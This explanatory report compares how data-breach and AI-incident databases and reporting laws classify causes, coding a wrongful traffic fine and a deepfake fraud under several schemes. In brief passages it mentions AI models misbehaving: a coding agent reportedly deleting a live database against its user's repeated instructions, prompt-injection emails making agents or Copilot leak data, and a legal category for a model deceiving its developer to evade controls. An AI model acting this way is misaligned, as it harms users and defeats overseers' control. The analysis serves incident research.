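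In *Massive Health Record Breaches Evidenced by the Office for Civil Rights Data*, Koczkodaj, Masiak and colleagues (2019) mocked the use of "unauthorized" to name only some breaches, since it could imply that the hacking incidents, which affected about 130 million people, were authorised.

A label can also become so common that it gives little information. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) analysed 6,612 breaches from the portal. In 2010, 68% were thefts and 4% were hacking or IT incidents. By 2024, theft had fallen below 2% and hacking had risen to 81%. In April 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights listed a breach at a Wisconsin health plan that affected 533,809 people as "Hacking/IT Incident" and "Network Server". Those fields would look the same for ransomware, a stolen password or an unpatched flaw.

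*Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* had to identify ransomware by searching the event descriptions for ransom demands, cryptocurrency payments, encrypted systems and the names of known gangs. An analysis that Ignatovski cites found that ransomware's share of breaches rose and then dropped to 11% by 2024. The hacking label did not show that drop, because its use had hardly fallen from its peak.

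### Recoding the health portal

The breached organisation chooses the label on the portal. It has 60 days to report under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and may not yet know what happened. John Jiang of Michigan State University and Ge Bai of Johns Hopkins University checked these labels in a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They read the detailed descriptions of 1,138 breaches between October 2009 and December 2017 and reclassified each case against set benchmarks.

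Healthcare Dive reported that the organisations had classified 77.6% of the cases correctly. The other 22.4%, about 255 breaches, were either labelled "unknown" or misclassified.

Jiang and Bai also classified breaches by whether they began inside or outside the organisation, which the portal's list leaves out. They traced 53% to the inside. Someone relying on the portal's labels would probably have guessed a lower share. Theft made up 40.5% of the portal's breaches up to June 2017, by Koczkodaj and colleagues' count, and hacking made up 19% up to the end of that year, by Ignatovski's yearly figures. Attributing both to outsiders would leave only about 40% for insiders.

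Much of the difference comes from theft. Jiang and Bai attributed 32.5% of the breaches to theft by outsiders or unknown people and 9% to theft by current or former employees. The total, 41.5%, is almost exactly the share that the portal labels as theft, but the recoding showed that insiders committed more than a fifth of these thefts.

Internal breaches can be deliberate as well as accidental, but the publicity for the study didn't make this distinction clear. In MSUToday's *Health care providers* (2018), Michigan State's account of the research, Jiang attributed more than half of the cases to "internal negligence". But the 53% includes thefts by employees, which were not negligence. Excluding them leaves 44%, which probably still includes deliberate acts, since Jiang's examples include employees who opened data without authorisation. Mailing mistakes by employees alone accounted for 10.5%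 of all breaches. The share of honest mistakes was therefore between 10.5% and 44%, a wide range for the figure a hospital would most want when planning staff training.

The sample also calls for caution because it covers about half of the 2,181 breaches that Ignatovski counts for the same years. Hacking made up 12% of the sample, against 19% of the portal's labels. The recoding may have moved some cases out of hacking, or the sample may have held fewer of them. Hacking's share also rose quickly, which the average doesn't show. It already accounted for 42% of the breaches reported in 2017, though MSUToday's headline said that health care providers, not hackers, leaked more of the public's data.

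### The four questions in VERIS

Verizon had a different problem because the organisations that supply its cases each described incidents in their own way. Verizon's *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe* dates the VERIS vocabulary to 2010 and quotes Wade Baker, who led the work, on the lack of a universal language for security incidents.

VERIS splits an incident into four parts instead of recording a single cause. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a cybersecurity research group, phrases these parts as questions.

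1. **Actor:** whose actions affected the asset? The actor can be external, internal or a partner, such as a supplier. A supplier counts as an actor only if it set off the incident. If an attacker merely came in through the supplier's network, the actor is external.
2. **Action:** what did the actor do? The coder chooses from seven categories and then from more specific varieties within them.
3. **Asset:** what did the action affect? It may be a server, a laptop, a router or a stack of paper. It may also be a person, because a phishing email works on the employee before it works on any machine.
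4. **Attribute:** how did the asset suffer? The options are confidentiality (someone saw or took the data), integrity (someone altered something) and availability (the owner lost the use of it).

The actions come closest to what most people mean by a cause. Verizon defines the seven categories roughly as follows, with examples added here:

| Action | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Getting around technical safeguards on purpose | Logging in with a stolen password |
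| Malware | Harmful software that runs without the owner's informed consent | Ransomware |
| Social | Deceiving, manipulating or intimidating people | A phishing email |
| Misuse | Using entrusted access or resources in a way the organisation did not intend | Emailing company files to a private account |
| Physical | Deliberate acts that involve proximity, possession or force | Stealing a laptop |
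| Error | Something done wrongly, or left undone, by accident | Posting a letter to the wrong patient |
| Environmental | Natural events and hazards around the equipment | A flood in the server room |

VERIS records the actor, action, asset and affected attributes separately, so its records distinguish a stolen laptop from a lost one. VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* classifies a lost laptop as an Error (variety "Loss") by an internal actor, with the asset "Laptop" and a loss of confidentiality and availability. A stolen laptop has an external actor and a Physical action, but the same asset and attributes. Analysts can therefore count laptops, thefts or accidents from the same records.

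VERIS is unusual among security vocabularies because it includes accidents. When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense matched VERIS to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, it had to leave out the Error and Environmental categories because ATT&CK describes only what adversaries do. An AI incident database that took its causes from a catalogue of attacks would have no category for failures that involve no attacker.

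Coders still need rules for awkward cases. The guidelines of the VCDB (the VERIS Community Database) put consistency above completeness, so all records of lost laptops should look alike. If an attacker guesses a password, the coder must record that one credential was disclosed, even if the attacker took nothing else. According to the guidelines, this seems odd but is a simple rule that everyone can apply in the same way. The rule also affects the breach statistics, because an incident with a confirmed disclosure counts as a breach.

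VERIS allows more than one category per question. A coder records every action that played a part, so one breach can count under Hacking, Malware and Social at once. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) gives the example of five breaches by botnets (networks of hijacked computers). All five involved phishing, software that records keystrokes, and stolen passwords, so Social, Malware and Hacking each apply to 100% of the breaches, and the percentages add up to 300%.

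In the 2026 DBIR, Hacking appeared in 64% of breaches, Malware in 63% and Social in 21%. These figures total more than 100% because a breach can fall into more than one category. Hacking and Malware alone add up to 127%, so at least 27% of breaches must have involved both. A list that allowed only one label per breach would lose that overlap.

### One breach in both systems

In an invented example, a hospital billing clerk copies 8,000 patient files to her personal cloud account to finish work at home, which hospital policy forbids. Two weeks later, a criminal sends her a fake login page, steals the password to that account, and downloads the files to sell.

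| System | How a coder might record it |
|---|---|
| Clearinghouse label | HACK or INSD |
| Health portal label | Hacking/IT Incident or Unauthorized Access/Disclosure |
| VERIS actor | Internal (motive: convenience) and External (motive: financial) |
| VERIS action | Misuse, Social and Hacking |
| VERIS asset | Person and Server |
| VERIS attribute | Integrity and Confidentiality |

HACK is the natural choice in the Clearinghouse's list, but it leaves out the clerk's role. The hospital would see another outside attack and might spend money protecting a server that nobody attacked. INSD leaves out the criminal and groups the clerk with employees who sell patient data. The portal's definition of hacking refers to intrusions into the systems of the hospital or its contractors. The clerk's private account is not one of those systems, so a coder who read the definition strictly would use the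 residual category.

The VERIS record keeps both people and all three actions. (The record includes integrity because Verizon counts the manipulation of a person as a loss of integrity.) But the VERIS documentation warns that the codes show only what occurred somewhere in the same incident, not which actor performed which action on which asset.

So a quite different breach could produce the same codes. Suppose the criminal had tricked the clerk into giving up her hospital password and taken the files from the hospital's server, and investigators had then noticed that she also kept copies at home. The record would again list Misuse, Social and Hacking, even though this breach, unlike the original, would have happened if she had followed the rule. Verizon has considered adding the order of events in a version 2.0 of the vocabulary, which would help but still wouldn't show which events depended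 on which others.

Another problem with recording several values is that the number recorded depends on how much detail is available. A thorough investigation of the clerk's case yields three actions, while a short notice that "an unauthorised party obtained patient files" might yield one. If investigations improve from one year to the next, the share of breaches involving Misuse can rise even if employees' behaviour hasn't changed.

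### Error and Misuse

VERIS separates Error from Misuse by whether the person meant to do the act. If a clerk sends files to herself knowing that she shouldn't, VERIS classifies it as Misuse, even if she meant no harm. It would be an Error if she had mistyped an address and sent the files to a stranger.

Such cases are common. The 2026 DBIR includes 766 breaches that Verizon classifies as "Privilege Misuse". Convenience was the motive in 60% of them, financial gain in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. In Verizon's typical case of convenience, which is very close to the invented one, an employee who wants to work from home breaks the rules and causes a breach by emailing company data to a personal account.

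Even Verizon describes its own categories inconsistently. When discussing Privilege Misuse, it refers to "insider malice" and "malicious insider breaches", although most of the cases with a known motive involved no malice. When discussing errors, it criticizes people who cause breaches for expediency or convenience, which sounds more like Misuse.

The line between Error and Misuse is also hard to apply. Suppose an administrator leaves a customer database open to the internet. If he forgot to set a password, that is an Error. If he knew company policy required a password but skipped it because setting one would have delayed a launch, that is Misuse. The open database looks the same in both cases, so a coder can tell them apart only if someone asked the administrator, who has good reason to say he forgot even if he didn't.

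For AI incidents, this is an argument for recording intent and rule-breaking in separate fields. The two can combine in every way:

| Invented case | Did someone break a rule? | Did someone intend harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A salesperson has an AI agent copy the customer list for a competitor | Yes | Yes |
| A programmer pastes company code into a private chatbot account to fix a bug faster | Yes | No |
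| A chatbot gives a customer wrong advice in ordinary use | No | No |
| A student humiliates a classmate with an image tool whose terms don't forbid it | Not the tool's | Yes |

VERIS would put both the salesperson and the programmer under Misuse. The definition of misuse for AI incidents covers the salesperson and the student but not the programmer. Someone who pooled the two kinds of data under "misuse" would be counting different things together.

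The programmer's case is not rare. In Verizon's data from software that monitors files leaving a company, the use of unapproved AI services had become the third most common non-malicious act by insiders, up fourfold in a year. Source code was by far the most common material these insiders submitted. If a database has only one category for misuse, a rise in such cases could look like a rise in people deliberately using AI to cause harm.

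The 2017 questionnaire for the health portal's breaches nearly solves this problem. Coders use two separate scales from 1 to 5 to rate whether malicious intent caused the incident and whether accidental human error did. The clerk who breaks a rule by copying files home would score low on both, unlike the thief or the colleague who mistyped an address. Landwehr and colleagues allowed for cases like hers in 1994 by including flaws that were intentional but not malicious. A field for rule-breaking would also record which rule was broken, since company policies, a chatbot's terms of service and criminal laws are very different kinds of rules.

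### The lists that regulators use

Regulators who collect reports of outages and attacks tend to ask for a "root cause" from a short list. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published yearly figures on serious telecom incidents for more than a decade, grouped into four causes: system failures, human errors, malicious actions and natural phenomena. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, uses five categories: malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error, and external events.

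Both lists include malice, human error and broken technology. They treat malice as one cause among several, whereas VERIS records motive separately from action. As a result, the lists have no obvious place for someone who knowingly breaks a rule to save time, since that person is neither malicious nor, strictly speaking, mistaken.

ENISA's and DORA's lists of causes treat organisational failures differently. Suppose a network engineer makes a change that nobody reviewed, because the company had no procedure for reviewing changes, and the service goes down. Under ENISA's list, this would most likely be a human error. DORA's list also includes process failure, which places the fault with the company. A telecom operator that switched to DORA's categories could therefore report fewer human errors even if its engineers were no more careful than before.

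ENISA and DORA also treat suppliers differently. ENISA assigns an incident one of four causes and flags third-party involvement separately, much as the Identity Theft Resource Center now does with subcontractors. DORA puts third-party failures under external events, alongside natural disasters. If an engineer at a cloud company mistypes a setting and takes down both a phone network and a bank, the phone company can report a human error with a third-party flag, while the bank can report an external event. A comparison of the two sectors would then list the same mistake under different causes.

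The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, has tried to reduce these differences between countries. In April 2025 it published FIRE, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, because banks operating in several countries had to describe the same incident differently to each authority. Like DORA's rules, FIRE covers operational failures as well as cyberattacks and lets a firm report in stages, so the firm need not name a cause on the first day. But FIRE is a template, not a law, and each authority decides how much of it to adopt, so two countries that use it can still collect different details about causes.

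## How AI incident databases classify causes

AI incident databases have no agreed list of causes. AIID shows labels from three taxonomies, the OECD has its own reporting framework, and researchers who study AI agents or attacks on AI systems have built other schemes. Coding the same two incidents in each scheme makes the differences easier to see.

One incident led to a wrongful traffic fine. In 2021, a camera in Bath, England, photographed a woman walking in a bus lane in a shirt with the word KNITTER on it. The camera read the word as the number plate KN19TER, apparently because of her bag strap. David Knight, who owned the car with that plate and lived 120 miles away in Surrey, received a £90 fine, according to PetaPixel's *Traffic Camera Mistakes Woman for Car, Issues Ticket to Car Owner* (2021). The council agreed to cancel the fine. Nobody was using or attacking the camera to cause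 harm, so this was a failure.

The other is a deepfake fraud in Nanjing, China. A man illegally bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get past a payment platform's facial recognition. He got into 23 people's accounts, stole 15,996 yuan (about $2,200) and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). He used one AI system as a tool, which is misuse, and used it to get past another, which is an attack on an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1163*, which gives his name as Fu, lists both the face-swapping software and the payment platform as implicated systems.

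AIID hosts several taxonomies instead of one canonical version because its founders expected reasonable people to have well-founded reasons to classify cases like these differently (McGregor, 2021, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*). Its *List of taxonomies* now has three entries, and contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies.

### Causes and harms

Some taxonomies record why an incident happened, and others record what harm it did. Sidhu and colleagues put the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) and MIT's causal taxonomy in the group that records causes. They put the harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and MIT's domain taxonomy in the group that records harm.

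The same harm can have different causes. A false story about a politician may come from a chatbot's error or from a propagandist, and both can count as misinformation in a harm taxonomy. If that category grows, the total doesn't show whether failures or misuse increased.

MIT's domain taxonomy mixes harms and causes. Two of its seven domains, "Discrimination & toxicity" and "Misinformation", describe harms, while "Malicious actors & misuse" and "AI system safety, failures & limitations" describe causes. A deepfake of a candidate could therefore go under misinformation or malicious actors. The AI Incident Database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors, 261 under system failures, 219 under discrimination and 109 under misinformation. The first two figures are not a reliable comparison of misuse with failure, because some of the misuse is probably under misinformation and many of the discrimination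 cases are probably failures.

### Goals, Methods and Failures

GMF records more technical detail than the other schemes. It covers what the system was for, how its developers built it, and which technical weaknesses led to the harm.

Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, illustrate their method with the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The annotator starts with the system's goal, translation, which is obvious from the news reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and uses them and expert knowledge of such systems to infer the likely method (a neural network) and failures (biased and limited training data).

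News reports rarely explain why a model went wrong, so annotators also mark how sure they are of each label. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed to the incident and a "potential" failure as one that probably did. When Pittaras and McGregor had covered about 12% of the database, roughly half of their labels were "known" and half were "potential".

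For the Bath fine, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 171* lists the goal (licence plate recognition) and the technologies (object detection and optical character recognition) as known. It lists no known technical failure and four potential ones:

- context misidentification
- a misconfigured threshold
- misconfigured aggregation
- generalization failure, which means that a system does badly in situations unlike those it learned from.

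The labels don't show whether these are four parts of one explanation or four competing guesses. An analyst who counts only known failures leaves out the incident, while one who counts every label counts it four times.

Counting potential labels as well as known ones can change which causes look most common. Among known failures on the GMF page, distributional bias (training data that misrepresents the conditions in which the system will be used) ranks fourth with 39 incidents, behind generalization failure with 68, unsafe exposure or access with 47, and lack of transparency with 42. Distributional bias also has 25 potential labels, and adding the potential labels to the known ones moves it up to second.

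GMF's annotation method also affects trends, because annotators consult earlier labels for similar systems. A wrong guess about one translation system can be repeated for the next, so twenty incidents labelled "limited training data" are weaker evidence than twenty independent diagnoses would be.

The list of labels is open, so annotators can add to it as the technology changes. With a fixed list from before transformers (the design behind today's language models), most incidents would now fall under "other", a problem that Sidhu and colleagues raise. But unless someone recodes older incidents, a label added this year will be missing from them, and the cause it describes will appear to be new.

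GMF doesn't cover misuse. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that annotators need not apply it where a system does harm without any technical failing, as with deepfakes. The Nanjing fraud therefore has no GMF labels. But the payment platform's facial recognition did fail, because it accepted a fake face. A coder who looked at that system instead of the face-swapping software could have filled in its goal, technology and failure. Whether an attack gets a GMF cause may therefore depend on which of the two AI systems the coder considers.

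### The MIT causal taxonomy

MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields:

- **Entity:** was the main cause a human, an AI system or something else?
- **Intent:** was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** did it occur before or after deployment?

The Japanese version of the AI Incident Database's page on the Bath fine, *インシデント 171*, shows the codes "AI", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment". The codes for the Nanjing fraud are "Human", "Intentional" and "Post-deployment". The taxonomy therefore separates this failure from this misuse, but it doesn't separate misuse from attacks. Whoever hid instructions in a petition to the Brazilian labour court was also a human acting intentionally after deployment, so that incident would presumably get the same three codes as the Nanjing fraud.

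The entity field holds only the main cause, so it also leaves out people who played a smaller part. The notice Knight received included the photograph, which showed a pedestrian and no car. Anyone at the council who had looked at the photograph properly could have stopped the fine, but the entity field is coded only as "AI".

The MIT intent field divides incidents differently from VERIS. The programmer who pastes company code into a private chatbot account falls under Misuse in VERIS. If the code leaked, someone classifying the incident with the MIT field would probably choose "Unintentional", because the programmer didn't expect a leak.

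Timing is the least informative of the three for incidents. MIT's researchers designed the taxonomy for lists of possible risks, where it is useful to separate dangers that arise during training from those in use. Most incidents in a public database affected someone outside the developer's premises, so most will get the same timing code. The code also doesn't show when the fault began. If a badly set threshold caused the Bath fine, someone may have set it before the camera went into service.

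### CSET's harms and mechanisms

CSET's first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, in 2021, included a field for intent. Of the 100 incidents classified, the database lists 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as "deliberate or expected". It defines an accident as an incident in which the harm arose from the system acting in an unexpected way. The intent field was therefore at least partly about how the system behaved, regardless of anyone's motive.

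Misuse may well have grown, but comparing those 4 incidents with the 283 now under MIT's "Malicious actors & misuse" can't establish that. The definitions differ, and Georgetown students assigned the earlier labels while software assigned the later ones.

CSET's second taxonomy concentrates on harm and adapts the framework in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) lists the four elements an event needs to count as AI harm: someone or something harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link to that system's behaviour. The taxonomy also distinguishes tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. The money Fu stole is a tangible loss, and Knight's fine is less clear because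 the council cancelled it, but classifying the harm doesn't explain how either incident happened.

CSET returned to causes in 2025 with *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which builds on more than 200 annotated incidents. It divides intentional harm into harm by design, misuse of AI, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harms, which are unintended consequences of deploying a system.

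Of all the schemes, this one comes closest to separating failure, misuse and attack. The Bath fine looks like a failure of human oversight as well as an AI failure, and the scheme has a category for the council's part in it. The Nanjing fraud could fit all three intentional mechanisms. It was misuse if Fu used an ordinary face-swapping program, and harm by design if the developer built the program to defeat identity checks. In either case it was an attack on the platform's facial recognition. A database that adopted these mechanisms would have to let coders choose several for one incident, as VERIS does with actions.

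### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues designed the Agent Incident Registry around what an AI agent did. Each of its 487 records has one of four causal roles:

| Causal role | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 |
| Someone only elicited output in a test | 2 | 0 |

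The 69 records with an AI system as the target leave out attacks in which the agent itself acted. If an attacker's email tricks an agent into sending out private data with no human choice in between, the coder records that the agent acted, because the agent made the damaging request. The whole registry has only 92 safety failures without an attacker, so at least 288 of the 380 records in which the agent acted must involve an attack, a disclosed vulnerability or a researcher's demonstration.

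An analyst needs another field, the disclosure class, to find the attacks. It separates 110 attacks or attempts seen in the wild from 92 safety failures, 199 responsible disclosures (mostly vulnerabilities that researchers reported) and 86 research demonstrations. The field mixes what set off an event ("safety failure") with how the event came to light ("responsible disclosure").

Kumar and colleagues also record whether anyone suffered real harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly caused such harm by deleting a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstrated capability because no one documented harm to a customer.

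The registry is unusually transparent about uncertainty. Coders enter an explicit missing value where the source doesn't support an answer, and 113 of the records are flagged because the causal role is debatable.

The registry would include neither the Bath fine nor the Nanjing fraud. The fine involved an ordinary number-plate camera, and the registry covers only generative systems and physical systems that act autonomously. The fraud involved a deepfake, which the registry excludes.

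### The two incidents side by side

The GMF and MIT entries in this table are AIID's own labels. The others are how a coder might reasonably apply the scheme.

| Scheme | Wrongful fine | Deepfake fraud |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Four potential technical failures, none known | No labels |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| CSET mechanisms | AI failure and failure of human oversight | Misuse, attack and perhaps harm by design |
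| Agent Incident Registry | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| VERIS | Error, by the council or its supplier | Hacking, by an external actor with a financial motive |

VERIS classifies the fraud well, but these broad codes would be the same if Fu had typed in stolen passwords. They don't show that he used AI or deceived an AI system. The Bath fine is harder to classify because VERIS was made for security incidents and the coder has to find a person or organisation to hold responsible for the camera's mistake.

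None of the AI schemes covers all four VERIS fields. MIT's entity and intent are closest to the VERIS actor and motive, although VERIS allows several actors and MIT allows only one main cause. GMF's technical failures partly match the VERIS action, but they cover only failures. AIID's "implicated system" resembles the VERIS asset when someone attacks an AI system. In a voice-cloning scam, though, the implicated system is the criminal's tool, and the VERIS asset is the person who answers the phone. CSET's harms describe what happened to people and property, while the VERIS attributes describe what happened to data and equipment.

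### How much of AIID has labels

CSET's first taxonomy covered every incident that AIID held in 2021, but annotators have since fallen behind. Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents in AIID in 2024. Of these, 214 (at most 29%) had labels from CSET's second taxonomy and 188 (at most 25%) had GMF labels.

According to CSET, its team annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since discontinued the work. That figure is higher than Paeth and colleagues' 214, perhaps because some annotations never reached the database. AIID had 1,505 incidents by June 2026, so CSET annotated at most a fifth of them. The 188 GMF labels would cover about an eighth, unless annotators have added many more.

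MIT's labels cover many more incidents because software assigns them. The four domain totals given above alone add up to 872 incidents, and Krawczyk and colleagues report that MIT's tracker had processed 1,366 by March 2026. But Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that no taxonomy yet covered the whole database.

As a result, people have assigned detailed labels mostly to older incidents. The Nanjing fraud, which reached the news in July 2025, has only MIT's labels. An analyst who wants to compare causes before and after 2024 must use either MIT's three short fields or the GMF and CSET labels, which become scarce just as generative AI spreads.

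Even an incident's list of applied taxonomies can overstate coverage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 200* describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals cloned an executive's voice and demanded €220,000. Its page lists both GMF and MIT but shows only MIT's labels. Counting only the incidents that have a technical failure filled in gives a more reliable measure of GMF coverage.

### Whether attacks need their own form

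Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that neither ordinary security forms nor general AI incident forms collect what people need to know about attacks on AI systems. After interviewing twelve industry experts, they proposed a form with more than 25 questions, including questions about the root cause, the attacker's intent and access, the type of attack, the target, and the defences in place.

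They argue that ordinary security forms don't suit AI systems, which differ from other software. The best-known catalogue of software flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program (CVE), lists weaknesses found in particular products. Researchers often already know an AI model's weaknesses, but not whether anyone is exploiting them. A weakness can also depend on details such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which companies may want to keep secret.

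The Nanjing fraud shows why the additional questions could help. Prosecutors said Fu breached only one platform. If he tried others and failed, a security team would want to know what those platforms' identity checks did differently. None of AIID's three taxonomies has an obvious place for this information, but Bieringer and colleagues' form has fields for the attacker's access and the existing security measures. On that form, the deception would also count as an evasion attack, in which someone alters the input to change a model's output.

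But the form leaves out AI used as a weapon, so it would cover only half of Fu's crime and none of a voice-cloning scam. Data from this form alone couldn't show whether misuse was growing faster than attacks.

Bieringer and colleagues consider several objections to their form. One is that attacks on AI systems were too rare in 2024 to need it, but this is hard to defend now that Kumar and colleagues have recorded 110 attacks or attempts in the wild. Another is that 25 questions are a burden, and Bieringer and colleagues are open to a shorter version. They also accept that existing AI incident databases could extend their own forms to cover security, though they would prefer a dedicated one.

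A common form is much better for statistics because people often don't know at first whether there was an attacker. Google's image search, for example, returned antisemitic pictures for "Jewish baby strollers", which looks like a failure of the search engine but was allegedly the result of a hate campaign. With separate databases for attacks and failures, such an incident might start in one and belong in the other, and it could end up in both or in neither. With a common form, an editor can reclassify the incident by changing a field.

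The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents is the main candidate for such a form, and the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on it. The framework doesn't currently cover how widely known an exploit is or how many products share the vulnerable component. OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the organisation's website that doesn't represent its official views, proposes that everyone fill in the common fields and that people reporting attacks also fill in security fields, such as the type of vulnerability. It warns against asking everyone the security questions, because they would get in the way when the incident is a robot injury or a human rights violation. The post classifies the Bath fine as accidental and the Nanjing fraud as an AI security incident, although MIT's domain label for the Nanjing case is fraud.

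The compromise seems better for studying causes, because shares of failure, misuse and attack make sense only if all three come from the same pool of incidents. It is also fairly close to the position of Bieringer and colleagues, since the post comes from people who have worked with several of them.

Even with a common form, attacks and accidents might reach the public data at different rates. Security teams often keep a little-known vulnerability secret until someone has fixed it, which would delay records of attacks. But product liability gives companies less reason to share accidents than attacks, a point McGregor also makes in slides published as NIST's *AI Incident Database*.

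### What reporting laws require

Companies can examine logs and settings that journalists never see, so mandatory reports could contain much better information about causes. But the main laws focus on how serious the harm was, and several leave the cause to a free-text description.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines as two days for critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must therefore decide early whether the system contributed, when it may not yet know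 why the system went wrong. US hospitals often mislabel breaches even with more time to report, so first reports under Article 73 will probably be unreliable about causes.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further. Bieringer and colleagues, writing while it was still a draft, expected it to cover root causes and fail-safe measures. The final version, from July 2025, includes a root-cause analysis in which signatories must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including safeguards that failed or were circumvented. An analyst could use those answers to tell a failure from an attack, but would have to read and code each one.

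California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A developer has 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. There is no separate question about the cause, but the qualifying reasons provide a rough one:

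| What qualifies under SB 53 | What it suggests about the cause |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, resulting in death or injury | An attack |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | A failure |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | A failure |
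| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Could be misuse, failure or attack |

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same definition and is due to take effect in January 2027. State lawmakers dropped an earlier version with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The individual reports can stay confidential, but California's Office of Emergency Services is due to produce yearly summaries of anonymised, combined figures from January 2027. The Bath fine and the Nanjing fraud would not appear in them, because neither comes close to meeting the definition of a critical safety incident.

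## Root causes and contributing factors

ENISA asks telecom operators for one root cause per incident, and MIT's causal taxonomy allows one main entity. These fields suit incidents with a single cause, but most incidents have several. The person filling in the form chooses which cause to record based partly on what they want to know, and sometimes leaves out one they don't want to admit.

### What counts as a cause

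Something is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Suppose a burglar tries every way into a flat and finally climbs through a window that the tenant left unlocked. The burglary required both the burglar and the unlocked window, so both are causes.

The but-for test counts too many things as causes. A burglary through a window, for example, depended on the invention of windows. People shorten the list in different ways. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood imagined a car that skids on a bend and overturns. The driver says he cornered too fast, the county surveyor blames the road surface, and the manufacturer blames the car's design. Each names the thing he could have changed. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people also single out whatever was abnormal.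 People don't blame oxygen for a house fire, but an engineer would blame it for a fire in a factory process that normally runs without oxygen.

The test can also leave out too many causes. If two intruders get into a company through different flaws on the same day and copy the same customer file, the file would still have leaked if only one of them had got in. By this test, neither intruder caused the leak, which is absurd. The result does explain why fixing a serious weakness sometimes doesn't prevent an incident.

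A contributing factor doesn't have to pass the test, because it may only have made the incident more likely or worse. The flat's broken alarm didn't let the burglar in, but it gave him an hour inside instead of five minutes. A root cause is the factor that investigators settle on as the underlying one. If they ask why the window was unlocked, they may find a forgetful tenant, then a latch that sticks, then a landlord who ignored three complaints about it, and they could name any of these as the root cause depending on when they stop asking.

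### The objections to a single root cause

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that attributing an accident to a root cause is fundamentally wrong. Hospitals and power stations have many layers of defence, so a disaster takes several small failures at once, none of which would be enough alone. These systems also always run with some faults, so investigators who find a fault after an accident could have found similar ones on a day when nothing went wrong. Hindsight makes the one they found look decisive.

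Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in their systems that appear on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The typical organisation had 16 such flaws to fix in 2025. If nearly every company has an unpatched flaw, finding one at a breached company doesn't explain why that company was breached and others weren't.

In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them, by deciding which parts of a messy history to connect. He thinks "human error" should be the start of an investigation, which should then ask why the action made sense to the person at the time.

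Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticises describing accidents as chains of events. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she points out that investigators can always trace the chain further back. They tend to stop when they reach an event that is familiar, has a known remedy or is politically acceptable as a cause, or when the information runs out. Looking for a chain of broken parts also leaves out accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Leveson would instead look for the controls that should have kept the system safe, including management and regulation, and ask why they didn't.

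Regulators and statisticians can reasonably reply that they need something they can count. Death statistics raise the same problem, since a man with diabetes might develop kidney disease and then die of an infection. Under the World Health Organization's rules, the underlying cause of death is the disease or injury that started the train of events leading to it, which here is diabetes. Each death is counted once, so the totals for all causes add up to the number of deaths. This is a counting convention and doesn't imply that the infection was unimportant. In the United States, statisticians also publish data on every condition named on the death certificate, so researchers can count infections too.

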